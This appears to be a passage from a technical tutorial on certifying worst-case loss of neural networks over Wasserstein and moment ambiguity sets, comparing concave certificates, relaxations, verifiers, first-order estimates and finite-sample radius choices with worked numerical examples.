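Neighbouring regions can sometimes share a concave piece, but this doesn't always keep the number of pieces small. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it k times gives a curve with 2^{k−1} peaks of height 1 and valleys of height 0 between them. A concave piece that reached 1 at two peaks would also be at least 1 in the valley between them, so every peak needs its own piece. A network of 30 layers with two units each therefore needs more than 500 million pieces, however we choose them.

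### A network with two units

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. It equals max(0, min(x, 1)), so two concave pieces are enough to represent it. Let f be the loss, with a single data point at −1, a transport cost of |x + 1| and a radius of ε = 0.5.

In the inner search, staying at −1 gives a value of 0 and moving to 1 gives 1 − 2β. No other destination beats the better of these two, so the bound is 0.5β + max(0, 1 − 2β). It is smallest at β = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. An adversary reaches this value by moving a quarter of the mass from −1 to 1, a distance of 2, which uses the whole budget of 0.5. Because f rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, the Lipschitz bound is 0.5, twice the true worst case.

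Now suppose the evaluator runs gradient ascent from the data point, −1. The network is flat around −1 and the cost rises in both directions, so −1 is a local maximum for every positive β and the search never leaves it.

| β | True inner supremum | True bound | Value from local search | Reported "bound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
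| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.25 the evaluator returns 0.125, which is half the true worst case. Minimising over β increases the error, because the returned value falls to 0 along with β.

Only an upper bound on the inner supremum can certify the worst case. A search finds values that the function takes, which are lower bounds on the supremum. Restarting it from more places can raise these bounds but can't turn them into upper bounds. Searches are still worth running to find witnesses. A restart near x = 1 would find the better destination, and moving a quarter of the mass there proves that the worst case is at least 0.25.

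### A price high enough to make the search concave

In 2018, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed avoiding the local maxima by using only dual multipliers so large that the transport cost outweighs the curvature of the loss. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) count this work among the pioneering uses of transport balls in deep learning.

Suppose the cost is squared Euclidean distance and the gradient of g changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then the function g(z) − β‖z − ẑ_k‖² is concave whenever β ≥ M/2, so gradient ascent moves towards its global maximum. If β > M/2 and S is the whole space, the search can stop before reaching the maximum and still give a certificate. If it stops where the function's gradient has length s, the supremum is at most the current value plus s²/(2(2β − M)).

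ReLU doesn't meet the assumption because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and no finite penalty weight can offset that jump. The method needs a smooth activation function, such as τ log(1 + e^{x/τ}), which approaches ReLU as τ shrinks and whose slope changes by at most 1/(4τ) per unit of x. With τ = 0.1 in the two-unit network, M is 2.5 and the smallest allowed penalty weight is 1.25.

| ε (squared distance) | Worst case of the smoothed network | Bound at β = 1.25 | Lipschitz bound |
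|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.125 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.625 | 0.707 |

The best dual multiplier is about 0.24, so the restriction makes the bound about five times too large. The restricted bound is still tighter than the Lipschitz bound at small radii, because it shrinks in proportion to ε while the Lipschitz bound shrinks only in proportion to √ε. For a deep network, the usual estimates of M multiply the norms of the layers, so the lowest allowed multiplier can be far above the best one. Zhu and colleagues' quadratic term restricts the multiplier in the same way.

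### Slopes and concave certificates

A Lipschitz bound needs only the steepest slope L of the loss. Finding L exactly is hard for a large network, so the common method multiplies the norms of the layers. In the two-unit network, the weights into the units are (1, 1) and the weights out are (1, −1). Each has Euclidean norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true slope never exceeds 1. Using this product as L raises the certified bound to 1, which is uninformative because we already knew that f never exceeds 1.

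Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the single slope with a curve. For each data point k, let the rate Δ_k(t) be the largest increase in loss from any move of length at most t. The maximal rate at t is the largest of these rates. Chu proves that the worst case exceeds the average loss by at most C(ε), where C is the lowest concave function that stays on or above the maximal rate. The loss doesn't have to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz.

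A move of length t raises the loss by at most C(t). Since C is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average increase over a transport plan is at most C evaluated at the average length, which is at most C(ε).

In the two-unit network, the rate is 0 up to t = 1, then t − 1 up to t = 2, and 1 after that. The lowest concave function above it is min(t/2, 1), which equals 0.25 at t = 0.5. So the theorem gives the exact worst case here.

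Chu also proves a lower bound, which gives every data point the same budget ε and makes the best use of it by moving part of the point's mass to one destination. The next table shows both bounds for the hinge loss at margins 2, 1.5 and 0.5.

| ε | Chu's lower bound | Worst case | Chu's upper bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.383 | 0.422 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.767 |
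| 1.0 | 0.722 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 1.167 |
| 1.5 | 0.917 | 1 | 1.167 | 1.667 |

The concave certificate's upper bound is no longer exact because it treats every data point as if it were the most vulnerable one. The transport dual averages the amounts by which each α_k exceeds the loss at data point k, while the certificate uses the largest of these amounts, so the two agree when there is only one data point.

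If the loss is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and the model passes every test, the certificate is ε divided by the shortest distance from any data point to a failure (or 1, if that is smaller). In the earlier example, 10 prompts are two edits from a failure and 90 are five edits away. The certificate is then 0.05 at ε = 0.1, which is exact, and 0.15 at ε = 0.3, where the true value is 0.12.

Computing the rates still requires a non-convex search around every data point, which Chu notes is often intractable for a complex network. The practical version is the adversarial score, a nondecreasing concave function F where F(t) is an upper bound on how much the output can change when the input moves a distance t from any starting point. Scores compose, so if one layer has score F₁ and the next has F₂, the two together have score F₂(F₁(t)).

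For a layer of n tanh units, with distances measured by the Euclidean norm, the score is

$$F(t) = 2\sqrt{n}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

With 16 units, this is 6.1 at t = 8 and never exceeds 8, whereas the Lipschitz bound grows linearly with t. Chu derives similar curves for normalisation layers, and for attention layers when the inputs are bounded in size. But for a ReLU layer the score is just t, so in the two-unit network it gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the layer-wise Lipschitz bound, while the theorem behind the score gives 0.25.

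The scores help more when the loss function itself has unbounded slope. Suppose the loss is the square root of the prediction error. Its slope is infinite at zero error, so there is no Lipschitz bound. If a network's output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, its score at ε = 0.01 is 0.01, and the concave certificate adds √0.01 = 0.1 to the average loss.

Chu tests these certificates numerically on a small network, with two layers of 16 tanh units, that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations. At every radius up to 0.001, the score is tighter than the Lipschitz bound. Chu also gives figures for GPT-3, a 96-layer language model, but these compare formulas for how well a model generalises from its training data and do not bound a worst-case loss.

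### Relaxing and splitting the units

Another way to get an upper bound is to replace each ReLU unit with something larger and concave. If the input s of a unit always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) \le \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l},$$

because the right-hand side is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph. A unit that enters the output with a negative weight is already concave and can stay as it is. In deeper networks the same relaxation keeps the convex lower side of each unit as well. The inner search is then a convex program, and its optimum is at least the true supremum.

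In the two-unit network only the first unit needs the chord. The outcome depends heavily on the range of inputs.

| Support S | Worst case | Bound from the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

On the widest range, the chord has height 1 at the data point, where the true output is 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 removes this error, because the first unit is 0 on the left part and x on the right, so neither part needs a chord. The larger of the two optima then gives the exact bound of 0.25.

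Mixed-integer programming automates the cutting. It gives each unit a binary variable that records whether the unit is active. The solver fixes some of these variables, relaxes the rest and discards any branch whose upper bound is below a value it has already found. In the worst case it has to visit exponentially many branches. If it stops early, its upper bound over the remaining branches is still a certificate, but the best value found so far is not, because it is only a lower bound.

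Bai and colleagues list several verifiers of this kind, based on linear relaxations (Wong and Kolter, 2018), semidefinite relaxations (Raghunathan and co-workers, 2018) and off-the-shelf solvers (Tjeng and co-workers, 2019). These verifiers check, one image at a time, whether any change of limited size can make the model misclassify the image.

A verifier's answers are easy to convert into a distributional certificate. Suppose that, for 700 of 1,000 test images, a verifier proves that no change of length below 0.5 causes a failure, and that it reaches no conclusion about the other 300. If we count those 300 as failures and set β = 2, then α_k is 0 for each verified image and 1 for each of the others, so the worst-case failure rate is at most 0.3 + 2ε. With an average budget of ε = 0.05, the bound is 40 per cent.

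In general, the bound is the unverified share plus the radius ε divided by the verified distance. Calculating the bound this way seems the most practical route for image classifiers, because it reuses verification software and needs no further optimisation. It does not work with every kind of verification. For example, randomised smoothing builds a new classifier by adding noise to the original classifier's inputs, so its guarantee covers only the new classifier.

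### Shallow networks with a convex training program

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (2024), Pallage and Lesage-Landry avoid the inner search by using a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. They build on a 2020 result by Pilanci and Ergen, who showed that training such a network is equivalent to solving a convex program. The program has a separate set of weights for each pattern in which units can be active on the training data.

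In practice, the patterns come from a set of randomly drawn directions. Each input x becomes a longer vector that contains a copy of x for every direction that makes an acute or right angle with x, and zeros for the other directions. The prediction is linear in this longer vector, so with absolute error as the loss, the norm penalty for linear models gives the exact worst case over a transport ball, and a convex solver finds the best weights.

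The ball, however, is a set of distributions over the longer vectors. For example, the input (10, −0.01) makes an obtuse angle with the direction (0, 1), so its copy for this direction is all zeros. If the input moves a distance of 0.02 to (10, 0.01), the copy becomes (10, 0.01), and the longer vector moves by more than 10. The certificate is therefore exact for its own ambiguity set but doesn't cover a transport ball of the same radius around the raw inputs.

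It would cover them if, for some known number Λ, moving an input by a distance t never moved the longer vector by more than Λt. Every transport plan between inputs would then give a plan between longer vectors with at most Λ times the transport cost, so a radius of Λε would be enough. No finite Λ works here because of the jump. When the earlier layers of a large network do have a known slope bound Λ, the same argument lets an evaluator certify only the last layers.

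Pallage and Lesage-Landry also give a mixed-integer program that does apply to raw inputs. It computes the largest difference between the predictions at x and x + e, over all x in a bounded set and all e in a small convex set. With P directions, it needs 2P + 1 binary variables, including one for the absolute value in the objective. They use it to compare trained networks, and report that both distributionally robust training and ordinary regularisation made predictions more stable.

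The result is presented as a measure of stability, but it also gives a transport certificate. Suppose that no move of length t₀ or less changes the loss by more than c, and that the set of inputs is convex. We can divide a longer move, of length D, into at most 1 + D/t₀ such steps. The worst case is therefore at most the average loss plus c + cε/t₀. For the two-unit network with t₀ = 0.1, c is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, slightly above the Lipschitz bound.

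These methods are for small models. Pallage and Lesage-Landry say that training is fairly fast at a reasonable size, and their own experiments needed fewer than 300 neurons and 3,000 samples. One of their applications predicts the hourly electricity use of 16 buildings in Montréal.

### First-order estimates

Gradients offer a much cheaper way to estimate the worst case. In Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, the main theorem describes how the worst case grows when the radius is very small. Let r be the radius of a p-Wasserstein ball with p > 1, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a fixed model and a finite sample the theorem gives

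$$W \approx \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N g(\hat z_k) + r \left( \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^N \|\nabla g(\hat z_k)\|_*^q \right)^{1/q},$$

with an error that shrinks faster than r. The loss must have a continuous gradient that does not grow too quickly.

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near each data point. Suppose there are two data points with gradients of length 3 and 1, and p = 2. The adversary raises the average loss most by moving each point in proportion to its gradient, by 1.34r and 0.45r. The root mean square of these moves is r, and the average loss rises by √((9 + 1)/2) r, or about 2.24r.

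Bartl and colleagues propose the second term, without the factor r, as a measure of a network's sensitivity to adversarial inputs. They compare the approximation with exact values in an option-pricing example, where the worst case can be computed.

The formula underestimates the worst case for the two-unit network. The network's gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimate is 0 at every radius. With squared distance as the cost, the true worst case is r²/4 for radii up to 2. The error therefore shrinks faster than r, as the theorem requires, but it is 0.25 at r = 1. The network has corners, but smoothing them slightly changes these values little. With plain distance as the cost, the worst case is ε/2, so the estimate gets even the initial growth rate wrong. An adversary with a tiny budget can then move a tiny mass a long way, and the gradient at the data point gives no information about the network's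 output there. The theorem excludes this case by requiring p > 1.

Bai and colleagues extend this approach to large image classifiers. They tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist adversarial changes, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They used 60 networks for limits on the largest pixel change and 20 for limits on Euclidean distance.

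Accuracy under attack is harder to estimate than average loss because accuracy has no useful gradient. One method assumes that an attack barely changes the average loss among correctly classified images or among misclassified ones, so the overall average rises only because more images become misclassified. Suppose these two averages are 0.2 and 3 and the model is right 90 per cent of the time, so the overall average loss is 0.48. If the first-order formula predicts that an attack raises this to 0.8, the accuracy must fall to (3 − 0.8)/(3 − 0.2), or about 79 per cent.

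The main advantage of the estimates is speed. For a batch of 100 images and the largest architecture, WRN-70-16, they take about 1.5 seconds, while AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, takes about 2,370 seconds.

Bai and colleagues call their lower estimate an asymptotic bound and warn that it is valid only for small attacks. In their own results, when every pixel can change by up to 8/255, the estimate for some networks is higher than the accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The true accuracy under attack cannot be higher than that measured accuracy, because every successful attack is a proven failure, so for those networks the estimate is not a lower bound.

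They also construct attacks that are valid witnesses. Each attack moves images within a 2-Wasserstein ball, which limits the changes only on average. The table gives the average accuracy after the attacks.

| Limit on changes | Same limit for every image (AutoAttack) | Average limit, cross-entropy | Average limit, DLR | Average limit, rectified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
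| Euclidean distance, 1/2 | 75.8% | 74.6% | 78.7% | 61.7% |

The last three columns use the same ambiguity set and differ only in the function the attack is designed to increase. DLR is based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest competing score. The rectified version ignores images that are already misclassified, so the attack uses none of its budget on them. For the pixel limit, the worst-case error rate averages at least 54.5 per cent over these networks. Running only the DLR attack would have given 21 per cent, with no indication that this was an underestimate.

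### Bounds and estimates side by side

These methods give the following values for the two-unit network, with plain distance as the cost and ε = 0.5. The true worst case is 0.25.

| Method | Value | Does it certify? |
|---|---|---|
| Both concave pieces searched | 0.25 | yes |
| Concave certificate with exact rates | 0.25 | yes |
| Lipschitz bound with the true slope | 0.5 | yes |
| Stability of moves up to 0.1 | 0.6 | yes |
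| Relaxation with inputs from −2 to 2 | 0.75 | yes, for that support |
| Layer-wise slope or adversarial score | 1 | yes |
| Local search at β = 0.25 | 0.125 | no |
| Gradient formula | 0 | no |

The same division appears in the experiments. Chu's certificates are for a network with 32 hidden units, and Pallage and Lesage-Landry work with fewer than 300. Bai and colleagues handle far larger image classifiers, but only with estimates and attacks. Language models are larger still, and they have many more layers, each of which can loosen the layer-wise bounds.

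A developer who wants a certificate for a large model may do better to plan for it before training. Saturating activations and layers with small norms keep the adversarial score low, and a small final classifier on top of fixed features has few enough regions to search exactly. If none of this works for a finished model, an evaluator can still report the loss of the best witness as a lower bound and the largest possible loss as an upper bound, which is the only upper bound that needs no analysis of the network.

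## What can still make the certificate wrong when the duality is exact?

Exact duality means the best certificate equals the worst case over the stated ambiguity set. But the solver's numbers may slightly violate the certificate's inequality, the set may not contain the distribution the model encounters in use, and the transport cost or the loss may measure the wrong thing. Recomputing α fixes the violation. More data reduces uncertainty about the population it came from, but not about how a later population will differ. The choice of cost and loss is largely a judgement, which is why some researchers consider the resulting bounds too conservative or arbitrary.

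### Repairing a solver's output

Solvers use rounded numbers and stop once every constraint holds to within a small tolerance. In the earlier example with mean 0, second moment at most 1 and loss max(0, z − 1), the best multipliers, rounded to four decimal places, are 0.1464 on z and 0.1768 on z², with α = 0.0303. These give a bound of 0.2071, which is false because the true worst case is about 0.207107, seven millionths higher.

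We can repair the certificate by keeping the multipliers and recomputing α. By weak duality, any β ≥ 0 gives a valid certificate once α is at least the supremum of g(z) − β·h(z) over S. If the solver returns a slightly negative multiplier for an upper limit, we first replace it with 0. In the example, the new α has to be at least 0.030307, so we can use 0.03031, which certifies 0.20711.

The multipliers don't have to be close to the best ones. With 0.1 on z and 0.2 on z², setting α = 1/80 = 0.0125 gives

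$$\tfrac1{80}+\tfrac{z}{10}+\tfrac{z^2}{5} = \tfrac15\left(z+\tfrac14\right)^2, \qquad \tfrac1{80}+\tfrac{z}{10}+\tfrac{z^2}{5}-(z-1) = \tfrac15\left(z-\tfrac94\right)^2 .$$

Both squares are nonnegative, so the parabola lies on or above both pieces of the loss. The certified bound is 0.0125 + 0.2 = 0.2125, compared with an optimum of 0.2071. Checking this proof only requires multiplying out two brackets, without square roots or rounding.

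Zhu and colleagues prove that their split of the gap between certificate and witness holds for every multiplier with a finite bound, so it also shows where a rough certificate loses tightness. The rough parabola touches the loss at −1/4 and 9/4. Masses of 0.9 and 0.1 at these points have mean 0, second moment 0.5625 and expected loss 0.125. The gap of 0.0875 equals the multiplier, 0.2, times the unused allowance, 0.4375. An unused allowance like this means that the multiplier on z² is too high, and the best one is 0.1768.

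A rounded witness may need repair too. Probabilities of 0.1464 and 0.8536 at 2.414 and −0.414 have a mean of about 0.00002, so this distribution is outside the ambiguity set. Subtracting the mean from both locations puts it back in the set and gives an expected loss of 0.2070. The repaired pair proves that the worst case is between 0.2070 and 0.20711.

### Methods that never reach exact feasibility

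Some algorithms aim to satisfy the certificate's inequalities only approximately. Kuhn and colleagues describe a cutting-plane method that enforces the inequality at a few inputs, finds the input that violates it most, adds that input and solves again. It stops when the largest violation is below a tolerance. Since α appears in every inequality with coefficient 1, raising α by the tolerance makes them all hold and raises the bound by the same amount. This takes far less computation than solving to a smaller tolerance. For the first-order methods in the same survey, the number of iterations grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

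The scenario approach enforces the inequality only at randomly drawn inputs. With three multipliers, about 840 draws give 99 per cent confidence that the inequality holds on 99 per cent of the sampling distribution. This does not certify the worst case, because an adversary may concentrate on the remaining 1 per cent. Recomputing α over all of S gives a valid certificate.

For all these methods, the new α must be a proven upper bound on the supremum. A local search gives only a lower bound, as in the two-unit neural network example.

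### Rounding errors and large multipliers

Interval arithmetic is one way to obtain a proven bound on a computer. It replaces each number with an interval that contains it, and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The second piece of the loss minus the rough multipliers' terms is 0.9z − 0.2z² − 1. For z between 2 and 2.5, interval arithmetic gives this expression an upper limit of 0.45, because it treats the two occurrences of z as if they could differ. The true maximum is 0.0125. Cutting the range into 500 equal parts lowers the upper limit to 0.0134, which is still proven. With many coordinates, such cutting soon takes too much computation.

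The repair fails if the supremum is infinite. In the earlier example with a single data point at 0, loss max(0, z − 1) and cost |z|, the best multiplier β is 1. If the solver returns 0.999999, the loss minus β times the cost grows without limit as z increases, so the supremum is infinite. Raising β to 1 fixes this and increases the β-times-radius term of the bound by only a millionth of the radius.

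A problem is ill-conditioned if small errors in its data cause large errors in its answer. A large β is a warning sign of this because it multiplies any error in μ or h. Large multipliers tend to occur when the ambiguity set leaves little slack. In the earlier problem with h(x, y) = √(x² + y²) − x and x capped at 100, β = 5,000 certified a bound of 0.0101. At the point (100, 0.03), the true value of h is 0.0000045, but single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, gives 0.0000076 because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Multiplied by β, the error is about 0.016, which is more than the whole bound. Writing h as y²/(√(x² + y²) + x) avoids the subtraction and almost all of the error.

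### Does the ambiguity set contain the true distribution?

Let P₀ be the distribution that generated the data, and let γ be the probability of error that the evaluator accepts. A moment set contains P₀ if each limit μ is at least the true mean of its moment function. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent observations between 0 and c, says that with probability at least 1 − γ the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

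$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2N}} .$$

Suppose harm scores can't exceed 5 and average 0.1 over 1,000 independent inputs. The upper limit on the mean has to be 0.294 for 95 per cent confidence. The Markov certificate then bounds the probability of a score of 1 or more at 29.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the mean were known to be 0.1. With 100,000 inputs, the bound is 11.9 per cent.

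A transport ball has to be close to P₀ as a whole. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the N data points are independent draws from P₀, and that the expected value of exp(‖z‖ᵃ) is finite for some a > 1. This second assumption makes very large inputs extremely rare, and it always holds on a bounded support. A concentration theorem by Fournier and Guillin then shows that, when the cost is a norm and inputs have m coordinates, the ball contains P₀ with probability at least 1 − γ if its radius is

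$$\varepsilon_N(\gamma) = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\gamma)}{c_2 N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)} .$$

This formula applies when N is large enough to make the radius at most 1. The case m = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m, a and the expected value in the assumption.

If the ball contains P₀, the worst-case expectation is at least the expected loss under P₀. A certificate for the ball therefore bounds the true expected loss with probability at least 1 − γ. The guarantee covers every loss function at once, so an evaluator may choose the model or the loss after looking at the data.

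The required radius is large. With N samples and m > 2 coordinates, it shrinks like N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2ᵐ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for 10 coordinates.

A simple case shows that a better proof would not help much. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube, and let the cost be the largest change in any coordinate. Moving the sample onto this distribution costs at least the average distance from a random input to its nearest data point. The inputs within distance r of a data point fill at most N(2r)ᵐ of the cube, which implies

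$$\varepsilon \ge \frac12\cdot\frac{m}{m+1}\cdot N^{-1/m}$$

for every ball that contains the true distribution.

| Coordinates | One data point | 1,000 data points | 1,000,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.228 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.462 | 0.431 |

In 10 dimensions, a million data points reduce the smallest possible radius only by a factor of four. With the same number of points and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average loss by 0.0012 in any dimension. If the model is fixed and sampling error is the only concern, the evaluator doesn't need a ball.

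Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves call the theoretical radius over-conservative, because the constants are larger than necessary, the formula does not depend on the values in the sample, and the bound can be correct even when P₀ lies outside the ball. They recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap, which repeat the analysis on subsets or random resamples of the data. This is sensible for choosing a decision, but an evaluator who does it loses the finite-sample proof.

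### Covering the loss instead of the distribution

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that having P₀ in the ambiguity set is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The bound only has to exceed one number, the expected loss under P₀.

In the cube example, let the loss be the average of the 10 coordinates. The worst case over the ball is then the sample average plus ε, as long as ε is small enough for the adversary to stay inside the cube. This worst case exceeds the true expected loss whenever ε is larger than the sampling error of the average loss. With a million data points, a radius of 0.0012 gives 95 per cent confidence that it does. A ball that contained the true distribution would need a radius almost a hundred times as large.

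*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) extends this idea to general classes of loss functions. Under its conditions, a radius of order 1/√N is enough for the worst case to bound the true expected loss of every function in the class, up to a residual of order 1/N (ignoring logarithmic factors). This works because taking the worst case over the ball adds roughly the radius times a measure of how steep the loss is, and the sampling error in the average loss is also small when the loss is not steep. Earlier results with this rate applied only in the limit of infinite data or to special classes such as linear models.

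*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) removes the residual, and *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) does so without requiring squared distances or smooth losses. Le and Malick assume a closed and bounded input space, a continuous cost that is 0 only between identical inputs, and a compact family of continuous losses with a finite entropy integral (a measure of how varied the family is). With enough data and a radius above A/√N, there is a probability of at least 1 − γ that the worst case is at least the true expected loss for every function in the family. ReLU networks satisfy these conditions if their parameters are bounded.

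However, the constant A is at least 48 times the product of the largest loss and the entropy integral. If both equal 1, a radius of 0.1 requires more than 230,000 data points. A also depends on a second quantity, which Le and Malick estimate only for linear and logistic regression. The theorem seems more useful for justifying small radii than for choosing a specific radius.

Le and Malick also identify a critical radius above which the bound is uninformative. For a single loss, this radius is the average transport cost of moving inputs from P₀ to the nearest input with the highest possible loss. In the earlier test set, 10 per cent of prompts are two edits from a failure and the rest are five edits away, so the critical radius is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 edits. With that budget, an adversary can turn every prompt into a failure.

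A radius can also be too small. Kuhn and colleagues report Blanchet and Shapiro's result that the effect of the ball becomes negligible compared with sampling error if the radius shrinks faster than 1/√N. For a typical loss, the bound then falls below the true expected loss in about half of all samples.

Divergence balls can cover the loss in the same way. For a likelihood ball with a radius proportional to 1/N, Kuhn and colleagues cite results showing that the confidence level approaches the correct value as N grows. If failures are rare, N may need to be very large. For example, if a model fails on one input in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that a test of 1,000 inputs contains no failures. In that case, re-weighting the test inputs certifies a failure rate of 0.

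### Conformal ambiguity sets

The guarantees so far assume that one fixed distribution generated the data and will generate future inputs. But patients with the same medical record may respond differently to a treatment because of biological differences not in the record. Each patient then has their own distribution of outcomes, and the data contain only one outcome from each. With more data, we can estimate the average of these distributions more accurately, but that average may be a poor guide to the next patient.

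*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) builds an ambiguity set for the distribution of the next case, starting from conformal prediction, which uses past cases to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. A previously fitted model scores how unusual each outcome is. If the region is allowed to miss the next outcome with probability ω, it contains every outcome that scores no higher than the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ω)⌉-th smallest of the N past scores. With 999 past cases and ω = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest.

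The leakage is the probability, under the next case's own distribution, of an outcome outside the region. Its average over cases is the overall probability of a miss, which is at most ω. By Markov's inequality, the leakage is therefore at most ω/γ with probability at least 1 − γ. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that puts at most ω/γ of its mass outside the region, which is 10 per cent when ω = 0.01 and γ = 0.1.

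Combining several regions makes the set more informative. For example, the loss might be at most 0.1 inside the 95 per cent region, at most 0.3 between it and the 99 per cent region, and at most 1 further out. Zhang and Zhu take a weighted average of leakage/ω over the regions and limit it to 1/γ.

| Regions used, with γ = 0.1 | Limit on the distribution | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
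| 95 per cent only | at most 50% of the mass outside | 0.55 |
| 99 per cent only | at most 10% of the mass outside | 0.37 |
| Both, with equal weights | weighted average at most 10 | 0.30 |

The combined set is a moment set with one moment function, h. In this example, h is 0 in the inner region, 10 in the middle region and 60 outside, and μ is 10. The multipliers α = 0.1 and β = 0.02 certify the value 0.30, and a distribution with all its mass in the middle region attains it.

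The theorem guarantees that the set contains the next case's distribution with probability at least 1 − γ, for any sample size. The past and next cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The weights on the regions must not depend on the calibration data or the next outcome. The guarantee is an average over cases, so with γ = 0.1 it could hold for 90 per cent of patients and fail for every member of a group that makes up the other 10 per cent.

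### Sampling error and distribution shift

Exchangeability and the assumption that future inputs come from P₀ both fail when the population changes. No sample from P₀ can show how large such a change will be. Two hospitals might test a model on identical data, though one will keep seeing the same kind of patients and the other is about to open a children's ward. Any rule that computes the radius from the data alone gives both hospitals the same radius, however many patients they have tested.

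It therefore helps to treat the two problems separately. Let ε be the largest shift away from P₀ that the evaluator wants to cover, and fix β before looking at the data. Weak duality gives, for every distribution P within transport distance ε of P₀,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g(z)] \le \beta\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{z\in S}\,\{g(z)-\beta\,d(z,\hat z)\}\Big].$$

The last term is an ordinary expectation under P₀. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does the supremum, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound on the error in estimating the expectation from a sample that does not depend on the dimension.

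For the 100 test prompts in the edit-distance example, with β = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the certified bound was 5 per cent for the ball around the sample. To cover shifts of up to 0.1 edits from P₀ itself with 95 per cent confidence, the bound rises by 12.2 percentage points to 17.2 per cent. With 10,000 prompts and the same proportions, it is 6.2 per cent. An evaluator can try k values of β by replacing γ with γ/k.

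The radius ε then has to come from outside the test sample. Differences between past populations, such as users in different months or countries, can help set it. Alternatively, the evaluator can report the largest radius at which the worst-case loss stays within a given limit. For the three margins 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the worst-case hinge loss stays at or below 0.5 up to a radius of 0.417. A reader who knows the application can judge whether an average change of 0.417 in the margin is plausible, and doesn't have to accept the evaluator's choice of radius.

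### What should a change to a prompt cost?

For discrete inputs, Le and Malick suggest counting the coordinates that differ. On text, this count can be large for a small change, because adding one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later word to a new position. Counting insertions, deletions and substitutions avoids that problem but still measures wording more than meaning. Adding "not" to an instruction takes one edit, while a harmless paraphrase may take 15. With an average budget of 0.1 edits per prompt, an adversary can negate one prompt in ten but paraphrase only one in 150.

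A neural network can turn text into vectors called embeddings, and paraphrases often have embeddings that are close together. But two prompts may have almost the same embedding even when the model fails on only one of them, and then even a tiny radius gives a large worst case. The ball also contains vectors that no text produces, which can make the bound too high. The radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the embeddings. If we multiply all embeddings by 10, a radius of 0.1 allows only a tenth of the original movement.

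Mixed data raise the same difficulty. Le and Malick's cost for classification data is the distance between the features plus a penalty κ if the label changes. Suppose that a model classifies every test example correctly and that all examples are further than κ from the decision boundary. Flipping an example's label then has a lower cost than moving its features across the boundary, and the worst-case error rate is ε/κ. With ε = 0.1, the same model and data give a worst-case error rate of 10 per cent for κ = 1 and 1 per cent for κ = 10.

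### Losses scored by a model, and users who react

For free-form answers, the loss often comes from a second model that acts as a judge, so the certificate bounds the rate at which the judge flags harm. To bound actual harm, the evaluator has to add the harm that the judge misses, which an adversary can also increase. Suppose that under the test distribution the judge flags 2 per cent of answers, and people checking a sample find that it misses harm in another 1 per cent. If no kind of input can be more than 5 times as common in use as in the test distribution, the certificate for the judge's score is 10 per cent, but the bound on actual harm is 5 × 3 = 15 per cent. For a transport ball, the miss rate on the test data isn't enough, because the adversary may change prompts into ones on which nobody has checked the judge.

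The worst case covers only the prompt distributions in the ambiguity set, and people can push the real distribution outside that set by reacting to how the model behaves. An attacker can do this by repeating one harmful prompt. Once someone publishes a prompt that makes the model fail, the old test data give no bound on how many others will copy it.

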